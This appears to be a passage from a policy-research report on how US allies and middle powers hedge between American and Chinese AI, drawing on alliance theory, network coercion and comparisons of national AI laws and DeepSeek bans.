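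Britain's compromise of January 2020 is a reasonably good example of hedging. The government let operators use Huawei equipment but capped the amount, so it risked American anger and also limited operators' use of a supplier they wanted. Both the permission and the cap concerned the same danger, dependence on Huawei. The cap left most of the network to other suppliers, which gave Britain a fallback. The government also adopted the policy openly, though it lasted less than six months. Britain was hedging only against a supplier, since nobody doubted which side it would take in a war.

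Cases involving AI are harder to judge. A health ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model because it is cheap fails the first and fourth questions. It might pass if it paid staff to keep both a Chinese and an American model working so that it could switch. Japan's Noetra project offers a fallback if an American developer withdraws its models, but a much weaker one if Washington restricts the Nvidia chips the project runs on. The third question therefore can't be answered without specifying what the partner might withdraw.

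The test also does not show whether a fallback would work in practice, so a government can pass all four questions with one it has never had to use.

### Whether a treaty ally can hedge

Evelyn Goh argues in the Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* that a treaty ally cannot hedge under a tight definition. If hedging means being ambiguous about which great power a state would side with, a defence treaty removes most of the ambiguity. Thailand and the Philippines have obligations to the United States in an armed conflict, including one with China. Haacke's definition is stricter and excludes any state that works hard to make a single power its main insurance, with or without a treaty.

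However, several of the studies that Chang cites count Australia, Japan and South Korea as hedgers. Kuik's matrix is also hard to reconcile with excluding every state that has an ally, because one of its two dimensions is the support a state expects from its main ally.

The two sides may be answering different questions. A defence treaty settles who will fight alongside whom, but not whose AI models a tax office uses or which standards body a country joins. If Chang is right that ambiguity has to be judged sector by sector, an ally can be fully committed in defence and still hedge on AI. It also has reasons to hedge. Haacke and Ciorciari note that states limit their alignments to manage the risks of relying on a stronger partner, including dependency, domination, and the two dangers that Glenn Snyder's theory of alliances weighs against each other, entrapment and abandonment.

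An ally can protect itself against the United States without hedging between it and China, for example by building its own data centres and pooling research with other middle powers while excluding Chinese suppliers completely. To hedge, it would also have to keep some link with China that Washington wants closed, as Kazakhstan did by joining both AI blocs. Most allies are likelier to protect themselves without hedging, because that gives Washington less to object to.

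Decisions in one sector can also affect others. Washington can respond to a decision about AI with one about troops or tariffs, and an ally has more to lose on both than a partner does. An ally can still hedge on AI, but it may lose some defence support as a result.

### A small calculation

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how the considerations pull against each other. Suppose a government depends on American AI models and is thinking of paying for a fallback. Let

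- *p* be the chance that Washington cuts it off,
- *L* the loss if that happens,
- *r* the share of the loss that the fallback would save,
- *c* the cost of the fallback,
- *q* the chance that Washington punishes it for hedging,
- *S* the size of the penalty.

Without a fallback the expected loss is *p·L*. With one, the government pays *c* for certain, still expects to lose *p·L·(1 − r)* from a cut-off, and expects a penalty of *q·S*. The hedge pays when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

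*p·L·r > c + q·S*

The left side is what the fallback should save, and the right side is what it should cost. In all three cases below *L* is 100, *r* is 0.6, *c* is 2 and *S* is 40.

| | *p* | *q* | Expected saving | Expected cost | Does hedging pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild pressure | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Washington punishes hedgers more often | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6 | 10 | No |
| Washington also cuts off more states | 0.25 | 0.2 | 15 | 10 | Yes |

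In the first case, the hedge is worthwhile only if the chance of punishment is 10 percent or less. In the third case, where a cut-off is more likely, that limit rises to about 33 percent.

A threat can therefore backfire. Raising *q* by one percentage point adds 0.4 to the cost of hedging, but raising *p* by one point adds 0.6 to the saving. A threat that makes punishment and cut-off more likely by the same amount therefore makes hedging more attractive. If *L·r*, the loss that the fallback would prevent, were smaller than *S*, the same threat would make hedging less attractive.

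The quality of the fallback matters as much as the politics. If *r* falls from 0.6 to 0.2, perhaps because the domestic cluster runs on chips from the country that imposed the cut-off, the saving in the first case drops from 6 to 2 and the hedge is no longer worthwhile. A government with a poor fallback and a cautious ally may be right not to hedge, in which case its inaction is weak evidence of whether it trusts Washington.

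The formula assumes that hedging does not affect the chance of a cut-off. If Washington uses the cut-off to punish hedging, hedging raises *p*. Suppose that in the first case it doubles the chance from 0.1 to 0.2. The government then expects to lose 12 with the hedge and 10 without it, so the fallback is no longer worthwhile. The formula also assumes that a government cares only about its average loss. A government that could not survive a cut-off politically would hedge even if that raised its average loss, as people do when they insure a house.

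The chance of punishment, *q*, also varies by country. *Better safe than sorry* (Simón and Figiaconi, 2024) studies why great powers accommodate hedgers they value highly. By that logic, a country that makes something the American AI industry cannot easily replace, as South Korea does with memory chips, should face a lower *q* than a country that only buys from that industry. If so, suppliers are best placed to hedge, although buyers have more to fear from a cut-off.

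### Why hedges fail

Korolev judges a hedge by whether the state keeps its territory and its autonomy. Georgia under Mikheil Saakashvili and Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych tried to hedge between Russia and the West. Both suffered serious harm to their sovereignty and ended up balancing against Russia. Malaysia and Vietnam have hedged more successfully between the United States and China. Korolev counts the Philippines as a partial success because it gave up some autonomy for closer security ties.

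In Korolev's account, whether hedging succeeds depends on uncertainty about the great powers' rivalry, on whether the state has protective options it can use when a risk turns into a threat, and on how prudently its leaders judge both. Hedging is fairly easy while that uncertainty lasts, but once the rivals start to balance in earnest, every mistake does more harm.

These causes fit the calculation quite well. Open rivalry raises *q* and *S*, the lack of a protector means *r* was always close to zero, and an imprudent leader has misjudged the values. The causes also suggest that hedges tend to fail when a government needs them most. A fallback that looked adequate in quiet years may depend on a power unwilling to provoke its rival.

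The results of hedging are hard to measure because, as John Ciorciari pointed out, good hedges "often contribute to non-events". If nobody cuts a country off, the hedge may have deterred the cut-off, or there may never have been any danger. Scholars can't easily agree even on the same case. Korolev builds on Ciorciari's 2019 study of hedging's uneven results and cites it as evidence that hedging ran into trouble in Vietnam, but then counts Vietnam among the successes. A finance ministry faces the same difficulty with an unused domestic computing cluster, since it knows what the cluster cost but can only guess at what it prevented.

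## Entrapment, abandonment and the other explanations

An ally that builds its own computing cluster in case Washington cuts it off may also make Washington doubt its loyalty. If American leaders then become less willing to defend it, the ally is less vulnerable to a cutoff but more likely to face an attack alone. Alliance theorists have studied this kind of trade-off since the Cold War, mostly in relation to war, and much of their work starts from Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984).

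### Snyder's dilemma

Snyder credits the ideas of abandonment and entrapment to a 1981 book on nuclear weapons by Michael Mandelbaum, and combines them into a single argument:

1. Nobody can force an ally to keep its promises, so every member of an alliance runs some risk of abandonment.
2. Allies rarely have identical interests, so every member also runs some risk of entrapment in a conflict that matters mainly to its partner.
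3. Strong support for a partner lowers the risk of abandonment, because the partner has less reason to leave. It also raises the risk of entrapment, because a partner who feels sure of help may become "more intransigent and aggressive".
4. Distance does the reverse. It restrains the partner, but the partner may start to doubt the alliance and look elsewhere.
5. A state therefore cannot lower both risks just by adjusting how much support it gives.

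The state must also choose between firmness and conciliation towards its opponent, and this choice interferes with the first. Conciliation may calm the rivalry, but it may also look like weakness to the opponent and disloyalty to the ally. Snyder's main example is Europe between 1904 and 1914. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, understood that Germany felt encircled as Britain, France and Russia drew closer together. He could do little to ease that fear because he worried that Russia and France would abandon Britain if he tried.

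A firm promise to defend an ally does more to deter an opponent, but a vague one gives the state making it more bargaining power over the ally. By this logic, President Trump's doubts about NATO give Washington more leverage when it asks Europeans for export controls, whether or not anyone intends this. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin 2026) counts European NATO members, Australia, Japan and the Philippines among the states that now have reason to worry about American abandonment.

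Theorists usually expect weak allies to fear abandonment and strong ones to fear entrapment. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) argues that weak allies often fear both. A strong ally worries more about entrapment mostly because it has little reason to fear abandonment, and it can usually refuse to join its ally's conflicts. A weak ally lacks the means to prevent or escape either outcome. In the late 1950s, for example, Japan feared that the American bases on its soil would draw it into a war with the Soviet Union or China, and the security treaty gave it no way to influence American behaviour.

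Peh and colleagues studied how South Korea handled three nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18. They argue that a weak ally in this position tries to restrain its protector by consulting it, gathering support from other countries and engaging the adversary directly. It also displays its loyalty, so that the protector doesn't mistake restraint for hedging. An American ally that talks to Beijing about AI escaping human control could be doing the same thing. The talks would look more like hedging if the ally were also building a fallback that relied on Chinese technology.

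Snyder deliberately leaves out domestic politics and treats each state as a single rational actor. He also thought the dilemma was weak in NATO in 1984. In a world divided between two superpowers, the United States had its own strategic reasons to defend Western Europe, so Europeans could quarrel with Washington without much risk. Open resistance is therefore hard to interpret. An ally that publicly rejects an American request on AI may have stopped relying on American protection, or it may feel sure enough of that protection to refuse.

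### When loyalty stops buying protection

Snyder's argument implies that allies that fear abandonment will align more closely with their partner only if doing so makes abandonment less likely. This holds even for a government that rates the harm of abandonment at 100 and of entrapment at 30, to use invented numbers.

| Protector | Ally's choice | Chance of abandonment | Chance of entrapment | Expected loss |
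|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Support | 5% | 30% | 14 |
| Reliable | Distance | 20% | 10% | 23 |
| Erratic | Support | 35% | 30% | 44 |
| Erratic | Distance | 40% | 10% | 43 |

The erratic protector is much more likely to abandon its ally, yet the ally does slightly better by keeping its distance. Support lowers the chance of abandonment by fifteen percentage points in the reliable case, a gain of 15, but by only five points in the erratic case, a gain of 5. In both cases it adds 6 to the expected loss from entrapment. The ally's best choice depends on how much the protector rewards loyalty, so an ally can become more afraid of abandonment and less obedient at the same time.

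South Korea's recent history fits this fairly well. Ko (2026), in *Alliance Dilemmas Under the Trump Administration*, describes how President Trump reportedly considered withdrawing all American troops, and suspended joint exercises without consulting Seoul. His administration also hinted that it might end the two countries' trade agreement. Seoul agreed to pay significantly more for the alliance, though less than Washington first demanded, and put more emphasis on defending itself. Leppo, in *Crafting Commitment*, surveyed South Koreans and found that an unreliable ally reduced their trust in the alliance and made them want less military integration. A survey of citizens can't show what a cabinet would do. Still, an ally's spending on domestic AI is poor evidence that it no longer fears abandonment, since that fear may be the reason for the spending.

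### Entrapment, entanglement and the American record

Tongfi Kim's 2011 article *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* distinguishes entanglement from entrapment, which people often confuse. Entanglement happens when an alliance compels a state to help its ally at a loss. Entrapment is entanglement in which the ally brought on the trouble by taking risks that the alliance agreement did not cover. A state that fights only to protect its reputation for keeping promises is entangled, and it is also entrapped if its ally behaved recklessly because it counted on the promise.

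Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every American military conflict since 1948 to see how far formal alliance commitments had driven American involvement. Over 65 years and more than 60 alliances, he found five cases in which they may have done so: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, Washington had other reasons to act, it limited its support, or its allies held it back. He also found four cases in which alliances kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it broke a commitment or restrained an ally.

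The political scientist Daniel Drezner called Vietnam "a pretty big exception", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances*. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues at RAND (2021) reviewed the wider literature in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* and were somewhat less reassuring than Beckley. They concluded that entanglement had contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam, Libya and two confrontations in the Taiwan Strait, but they knew of no war in which an ally had entrapped the United States.

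Beckley's finding is often useful in American debates, but he asked whether small allies drag the United States into wars. Canberra and Seoul have the opposite worry, that the United States will drag them into its rivalry with China. He addresses this only in passing, observing that American policymakers often wanted to intervene and "cajoled reluctant allies to join the fight".

*How to entrap your protector* (Onea, 2024) describes "reverse entrapment", in which a weaker ally follows its protector into a conflict to win favour, or because it fears sanctions, attack or abandonment if it stays out. Onea's examples are the Warsaw Pact states' participation in the 1968 Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and NATO's intervention in Kosovo. The ally in Snyder's dilemma fears both entrapment and abandonment, and here it accepts entrapment to avoid abandonment.

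Onea adds that the protector in such cases doesn't vitally need the ally's help. It may want logistical support or greater legitimacy, or it may be testing the ally's loyalty. This description fits some American requests on AI better than others. Washington needs Dutch cooperation on chipmaking machines, but it has much less practical need for a signature from a country that plays no part in making chips. Asking for that signature looks more like a loyalty test.

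### From war to chips

Onea's definition of entrapment requires military intervention, so no export rule could count as entrapment. Ko uses the word for almost any pressure that puts allies in situations they don't want. That is too broad, since it would make every unwelcome request a case of entrapment. In technology disputes, a workable definition would be an ally accepting lost trade or Chinese retaliation, under pressure from its partner, over a dispute in which it has little stake.

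Onea's test for entrapment in war is whether the state would have fought without its ally's efforts to draw it in. For technology, the equivalent question is whether a US ally would have imposed the measure if Washington had never asked. If so, the ally was acting on its own interests and was not entrapped.

The comparison with war is imperfect for three reasons:

- **The cost is smaller and more certain.** A war is unlikely but could destroy a country. A ban on selling machines to China costs money from the first cancelled order, and the exporter can tell ministers roughly how much. Governments should therefore bargain over the scope of controls more often than they refuse them outright.
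- **No treaty limits the commitment.** States try to avoid entrapment in war by writing down when they must fight. Defence treaties have no comparable clauses on chips. Onea thinks entrapment is likelier in informal arrangements, which have no clear point at which the commitment ends, and cites the Ottoman Empire, which drew Britain into the Crimean War without a formal alliance.
- **The ally's government may not get to decide.** A country normally enters a war only if its own leaders agree. An American export rule can bind a foreign company whatever its government thinks.

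The lack of a written limit already matters. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described American export controls as a "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict rules on a few technologies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares today's controls with those on the Soviet bloc, finds that the Biden administration greatly expanded the controls and that its successor seems to be going further. An ally that agreed to the first set of controls may come under pressure to enforce the next.

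Snyder's point that support emboldens an ally may also apply here. American controls leak less when the other countries that make chip equipment join in, so each ally that joins makes it easier for Washington to add more controls. But if an ally refuses, Washington might force compliance through its own law, which would leave the ally with the same lost sales and less goodwill.

The concept of abandonment needs less adjustment. Peh and colleagues, drawing on Snyder, use the word for withholding support as well as for leaving an alliance. The June 2026 cut-off broke no treaty obligation, because no defence treaty promises access to American AI models, but it withheld support that allies had counted on. Washington can also link technology to defence, as it did when it raised the future of South Korea's trade agreement during a defence dispute. An ally may therefore give way on chips because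 it fears losing American military support, and the public record may mention only chips.

### How control of a hub becomes coercion

Some American pressure doesn't depend on an alliance. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how a state can coerce others through the networks that carry money, data and goods. Businesses joining a network tend to connect to its best-connected members, because that is cheaper and more useful. A few hubs end up handling most of the traffic, and a user can't easily leave a hub unless many others leave too.

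Companies usually build hubs for efficiency or profit, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it for other purposes. It can read the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. It can also restrict or punish other countries' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

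Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by one New York bank. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials used SWIFT data to target groups that funded terrorism. In 2012 the United States and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts.

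A government that controls a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub, and countries that share the important hubs have to cooperate. Farrell and Newman thought in 2019 that Washington could collect information from American internet companies but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries out of the internet. Washington evidently has such institutions for AI models, since the June 2026 order reached foreign users through the American developer.

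Control over chips is shared, because the main hubs lie in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. The theory suggests that Washington therefore needs its allies' consent, but Washington has partly avoided that need by extending its own jurisdiction. Its October 2022 controls applied to American-made chip equipment anywhere in the world (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025). A proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would go further by using the foreign direct product rule to compel allies to match American restrictions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft*.

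The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected global networks to become less lopsided over time as new hubs appeared, and stressed that dependence runs both ways. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves and are hard to displace in the short to medium term. Their argument excludes goods that many suppliers sell without a common network.

AI seems to contain examples of both. Nobody has found a replacement for ASML's most advanced machines, but a government that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep using it no matter what any hub does. So Washington has good reason to want allies on American systems. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes the international part of the 2025 AI Action Plan as mostly pressure on allies to adopt American systems.

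If this kind of coercion explains compliance, the UAE should comply as readily as a treaty ally that depends equally on American chips. If fear of abandonment explains it, the treaty ally should comply more readily, because it could also lose American military protection.

### Agreement, money and politics at home

A government may adopt American measures because it agrees with them. Stephen Walt argued that states ally mainly against external threats, and Beckley found that the United States and its allies had usually fought together because their interests coincided. By analogy, a Japanese government that sees China as a danger to Japan might restrict exports without any pressure. As with Britain's Huawei ban, we can tell agreement from fear of abandonment by watching what the government does when Washington relaxes its own measures, as it did in 2025 over Nvidia's sales to China. A government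 that believes in the threat should keep its controls even when one that adopted them only to please its ally would no longer have a reason to.

Countries that sell to China have a commercial reason to resist American restrictions. Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled between 2022 and 2023 and doubled again in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. Some of this growth may have come from Chinese buyers stocking up before rules tightened, so the figures don't prove that The Hague was protecting ASML, but they do show how much stricter controls would have cost. Commercial interest can also favour American measures, such as when a ban on a Chinese supplier helps a domestic one.

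Domestic politics, which Snyder left out, can change an ally's bargaining position as well as its preferences. Kim, in *The Supply Side of Security*, identifies three domestic factors: strong opposition to the alliance, a leader who favours it, and whether that leader is vulnerable. Together, these could, for example, let a friendly but weak prime minister plausibly tell Washington that a harsh demand would bring the alliance's opponents to power. China Focus' *The Alliance Tax* reports that domestic and economic pressures increasingly push American partners to depend less on both great powers. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that alliance membership no longer guaranteed prosperity and security.

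What leaders say can also limit what they do later. Seo-Hyun Park uses the term "rhetorical entrapment" for cases in which leaders reframe a security issue in a way that makes it easier or harder to cooperate with an ally. Applied to AI, this means a minister who has repeatedly called Chinese technology a threat may find it awkward to refuse the next export rule, and a country that at first adopted only its ally's language could end up bearing the costs of the controls.

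Officials have their own ties to counterparts abroad. Anne-Marie Slaughter has argued that much international cooperation takes place in decentralised networks, where states gain "power with" others rather than power over them. Testers and regulators who share methods might keep working together on AI safety while their ministers argue about trade. Such networks are good at producing common tests but seldom have the authority to stop a large export, so this explanation works better for safety commitments than for security ones.

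### The brokerage thesis

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that some middle powers can benefit from the rivalry, whereas the explanations so far assume that they mostly react to pressure. Nobody fully understands why an advanced AI model behaves as it does, and different techniques for explaining the same output can contradict each other. Regulators therefore rely on tests, audits and certificates, much as they approve medicines based on trials without fully understanding how the drugs work. The United States and China also can't credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. A country with ties to both and trusted institutions can certify, mediate and translate between them, and so gain influence over the rules.

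Tran describes three versions of this strategy:

- **South Korea** delays and hedges. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, so siding fully with Washington would be expensive. Seoul obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment without a licence for each shipment. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them.
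- **Singapore** works with different partners on different subjects. Its AI governance framework, first published in 2019, draws on international good practice, and its regulators try to make OECD principles, international technical standards and Southeast Asian data rules compatible.
- **India** tries to change what the rules are about. As host of the G20 in 2023 it moved the discussion towards development and inclusion.

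These cases show middle powers using their positions skilfully, but none shows a country verifying American AI for China or Chinese AI for the United States. The Korean waivers depended on American goodwill and are easier to explain by commercial interest. Singapore mediates between sets of rules, but mostly not between Washington and Beijing. Tran doesn't claim a complete causal theory and allows that the three governments may not have acted deliberately. These concessions are candid, but they make the thesis hard to refute.

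Brokerage is also difficult in practice because a tester needs close access to a frontier model to certify it, and neither great power has much reason to grant that access to a country that might share what it learns with the other. Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards directly in November 2026. Brokerage may become important if the two governments agree on limits and need someone to check them. For now it suits a partner like Singapore better than a treaty ally, whose neutrality Beijing would doubt.

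### What each explanation predicts

Most governments probably act for several of these reasons at once. Each prediction below describes what an ally would do if one reason dominated, and the last column gives an observation that would count against that reason. As defined earlier, hedging requires a fallback and opposite measures towards the two powers.

| Explanation | What the ally says | What it builds | What it pays | What would count against it |
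|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fear of abandonment** | Repeats American warnings and stresses its loyalty | Membership of American-led coalitions | Real losses, especially when Washington links the request to defence | Allies that rely most on American defence refuse costly requests as often as the rest |
| **Fear of entrapment** | Calls for restraint and stresses the limits of its commitment | Channels to consult Washington, other middle powers and Beijing | As little as it can, with exemptions and end dates | It extends its controls further than Washington asked |
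| **Network coercion** | Cites American law as the reason | Substitutes for American technology | Whatever American rules require, until it has a substitute | States with good substitutes comply as fully as states without them |
| **Hedging** | Avoids naming either power as a threat | A fallback that would work without its main partner | Some displeasure from both powers | It gives up its Chinese link at Washington's first request |
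| **Shared threat perception** | Names China as a danger before Washington asks | Controls of its own design | Losses that it accepts without pressure or compensation | It relaxes its controls as soon as Washington does |
| **Commercial interest** | Talks about competitiveness and open trade | Subsidies and exemptions for its own companies | Little, except where its companies gain or lose few sales | It freely imposes heavy losses on a leading exporter |
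| **Domestic politics** | Changes its message with elections and coalitions | Whatever the governing parties can pass | More when voters or legislators demand it | Its policy survives a change to a government that had opposed it |
| **Bureaucratic networks** | Uses technical terms that officials in other countries share | Joint tests and common methods | Staff time and modest budgets, but seldom exports | Cooperation ends as soon as ministers quarrel |
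| **Brokerage** | Presents itself as a bridge between the powers | Certification and audit bodies open to both | The cost of those bodies, but not the cost of taking sides | Neither power uses its certificates or mediation |

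## Threats named in national AI strategies and laws

Middle powers' rules for AI models mostly deal with harm from the models themselves. Governments that also worry about China tend to address that worry in security directions and purchasing rules, and even there they may not name the country. Several American allies share Washington's view of the danger, but someone who read only the AI laws would conclude that hardly any do.

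### Rules for AI models in twenty jurisdictions

In August 2026 Schwab and colleagues published a clause-by-clause comparison of these rules in nineteen countries and the EU. Besides the governments discussed below, the sample includes Chile, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland and Taiwan. The researchers chose the sample to cover different regions and languages they could read, so the results may not hold for other middle powers.

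Between 8 June and 30 July, the researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a risk specific to such models. Loss of control over an AI system and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always counted as specific risks. From each document, the researchers extracted the provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded whom each provision binds and its legal force. They also recorded when a full search found nothing.

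Schwab and colleagues found 101 qualifying documents, only 42 of which define the kind of AI they cover. Of the 20 that are binding law, 15 lack a definition. They conclude that governments are most precise in the documents where precision has the least consequence.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have rules in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have rules in all four. But the rules rarely require much. Of 136 provisions on testing, six are in binding law and ninety let organisations assess themselves. Few define what counts as failing a test. Another 127 provisions ban a use, a capability or an outcome. Thirty-nine of these bans are absolute, and 27 of those include no means of detecting a breach.

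Of these governments' provisions on risk assessment, 21 concern fundamental rights and 21 concern cyberattacks. Eleven concern loss of control, 11 concern weapons, and five concern the concentration of power. The risks that dominated the 2023 Bletchley Park summit therefore appear less often in the rules than ordinary legal harms. Where they do appear, the text usually comes from the EU or requires a public authority to monitor them.

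These counts measure how much text a government has written, not how strict it is. The researchers based their categories partly on EU law, which they admit favours the EU. Nobody on the team read Korean, Arabic, German or Hebrew well, so they relied on AI-assisted translation with checks. They also left out defence and national security, partly because governments often don't publish those rules. A ban on Chinese suppliers would usually fall outside the study. The study therefore contains a lot about the danger from AI systems and very little about whether a government sees China as a threat.

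### From binding law to advice

The EU and South Korea have gone furthest. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to test their most capable general-purpose models by trying to make them misbehave. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's AI Office can fine developers who break the rules. A code of practice added in 2025 covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it binds only the companies that sign it. France and Germany have written little of their own on general-purpose models and rely mostly on the EU's law.

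South Korea's AI Basic Act (2025), with an enforcement decree from 2026, requires companies to assess and manage the risks of their AI. The Act can apply to a model because of its capabilities, its use, or its official designation. It doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. According to Schwab and colleagues, it addresses risks to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability.

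The Korean act seems to be an exception to the study's headline finding that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The study's detailed findings list Article 30 of the act as a second case. This is probably right, because the act applies to "AI business operators", which include developers.

Japan's AI law, also from 2025, promotes AI and contains no penalties. The study found no binding Japanese provision on general-purpose models. In practice the government works through purchasing. A 2026 guideline requires companies that sell generative AI to ministries to complete check sheets, and officials must verify a system before release and again after a major update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert cited Japan's security screening of telecommunications suppliers, where the guidance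 didn't name its target but everyone understood who it was (presumably Huawei). Japan could exclude Chinese AI from government in the same way, and a search for the word "China" would miss it.

Britain lists more kinds of AI risk than any jurisdiction outside the EU, but only in advisory documents. Canada has a voluntary code, but a Canadian expert interviewed for the study said it has little influence because the major frontier developers haven't signed it. The expert didn't expect a general AI law, since the government's priority is commercialisation. Canada's 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, promises more capacity to study AI but places no new duty on developers.

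India, the UAE and Brazil differ in the threats they name and in how binding their measures are. India's 2025 guidelines recommend human approval before an AI system takes a critical action on its own. The UAE's ethics principles state only that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. Brazil has binding rules for narrow cases, including how courts adopt AI and who may distribute synthetic material in election campaigns. Its general AI bill from 2023, which would put duties on developers, has not become law.

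### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The danger of relying on a foreign supplier appears more often in industrial policy than in safety rules. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes "sovereign AI" strategies in South Korea, Britain and the EU. These generally call for building everything at home, from data and hardware to models, and treating dependence as a weakness to eliminate.

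Liu thinks this goal is unachievable and can backfire. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Both countries are American allies, so the case also shows that a government can have reason to fear a friendly supplier. This does not fit well with the American view that dependence is dangerous mainly when the supplier is Chinese.

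AI that governments call sovereign is often quite American. Britain's Sovereign AI unit, which works like a venture capital fund, has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that belongs to Google's parent company. The British competition authority has also given the problem some attention, promising in 2024 to monitor partnerships in the market for foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. Schwab and colleagues found no other competition authority with such a role.

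### Bans on DeepSeek

A government that restricts Chinese AI gives up something useful, so the restriction is better evidence of its concerns than a strategy document. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones at a reported cost of $5.6 million. Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026).

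Governments reacted within weeks. Italy banned DeepSeek nationwide over privacy, and Australia banned it from federal government devices on 4 February. By the time South Korea blocked it on official devices on 6 February, Taiwan had also acted (Lim, 2025, *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*). Taiwan's defence ministry cited cybersecurity and privacy (OECD, 2025, *US and Taiwan tighten controls on Chinese AI investments and applications*). The Czech government banned it in its public administration in July. Surfshark, a VPN seller with a commercial interest in stories about blocked websites, adds Canada, Belgium and the Netherlands to the list.

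A government's stated reason for restricting DeepSeek matters because the company can fix some objections but not others. South Korea also halted new downloads of the app for the general public in February 2025, but allowed them again in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. No change in company policy could satisfy a government that objects because Chinese law can compel DeepSeek to hand over data. China's foreign ministry nonetheless treated the Korean measures as political, urging Seoul not to "politicize" trade issues, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*.

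When Australia banned DeepSeek, several American states had bans, but the United States had no government-wide one. The Homeland Security Department ordered civilian agencies to remove the app twenty months later, on 19 October 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). This sequence counts against the idea that allies restrict Chinese technology only because they fear losing American protection. Shared threat perception explains Australia's ban better, but the evidence is not conclusive, because American security officials were already reviewing the app when Australia banned it and the two governments may have shared their assessments.

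The American order is also broader than many of the allied ones. It covers outside services developed using DeepSeek's models, and the department warned that the models might contain malware. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* exempts open-source models if an agency can inspect the entire code, runs the model on a government system and takes suitable precautions. South Australia has the same exemption. These two Australian states see the danger as sending data to a Chinese company, so they accept a model that runs entirely on a government computer. Western Australia's direction applies only to DeepSeek (WA Government, 2025).

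These bans cause little disruption. Australian officials lost access on government devices to a chatbot that had become famous only about a week earlier, and they could still use it on their own phones. Giving up Chinese open-weight models would be far more disruptive, because companies and agencies build products on them. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". When that gap is small, banning Chinese models removes a cheap product nearly as good as the expensive one.

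Washington has also hesitated to ban Chinese models because of the cost. In July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban leading Chinese models after the success of Kimi, a Chinese model. The Commerce Department had considered restricting several Chinese AI companies the year before, but the October order covered only DeepSeek and only civilian agencies. A middle power that bars DeepSeek from official devices has therefore gone about as far as Washington has.

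The table applies the coding rule only to the exclusion of Chinese AI from official devices. Chip controls and coalition membership would need separate codes.

| Government | Main texts | Danger from AI systems | Who has to do what | DeepSeek on official devices | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | National AI Plan, 2025 | Model capabilities, misuse, future general AI | Existing law only; duties on developers proposed in November 2026 | Banned February 2025 | Adopt, at small cost |
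| South Korea | AI Basic Act, 2025 | Harm to infrastructure, health, rights and finance | Companies must assess and manage risks | Blocked February 2025 | Adopt, at small cost |
| Canada | *AI for All*, 2026 | Left mainly to research and testing | Voluntary code | Restricted | Adopt, at small cost |
| EU, including France and Germany | AI Act, 2024 | Loss of control, weapons, harm to rights | Developers must test the most capable models | Left to members, some of which restrict it | No code |
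| Britain | Guidance and the testing approach of 2024 | Widest list outside the EU | Nothing binding on developers | No general ban listed | No code |
| Japan | AI law, 2025; purchasing guideline, 2026 | Handled through purchasing checks | Suppliers to government must pass checks | No general ban listed | No code |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Loss of control | Advice | No general ban listed | No code |
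| Singapore | National AI Strategy 2.0, 2023; AI Verify, 2025 | Help with weapons, attacks on models | Voluntary tests | No general ban listed | No code |
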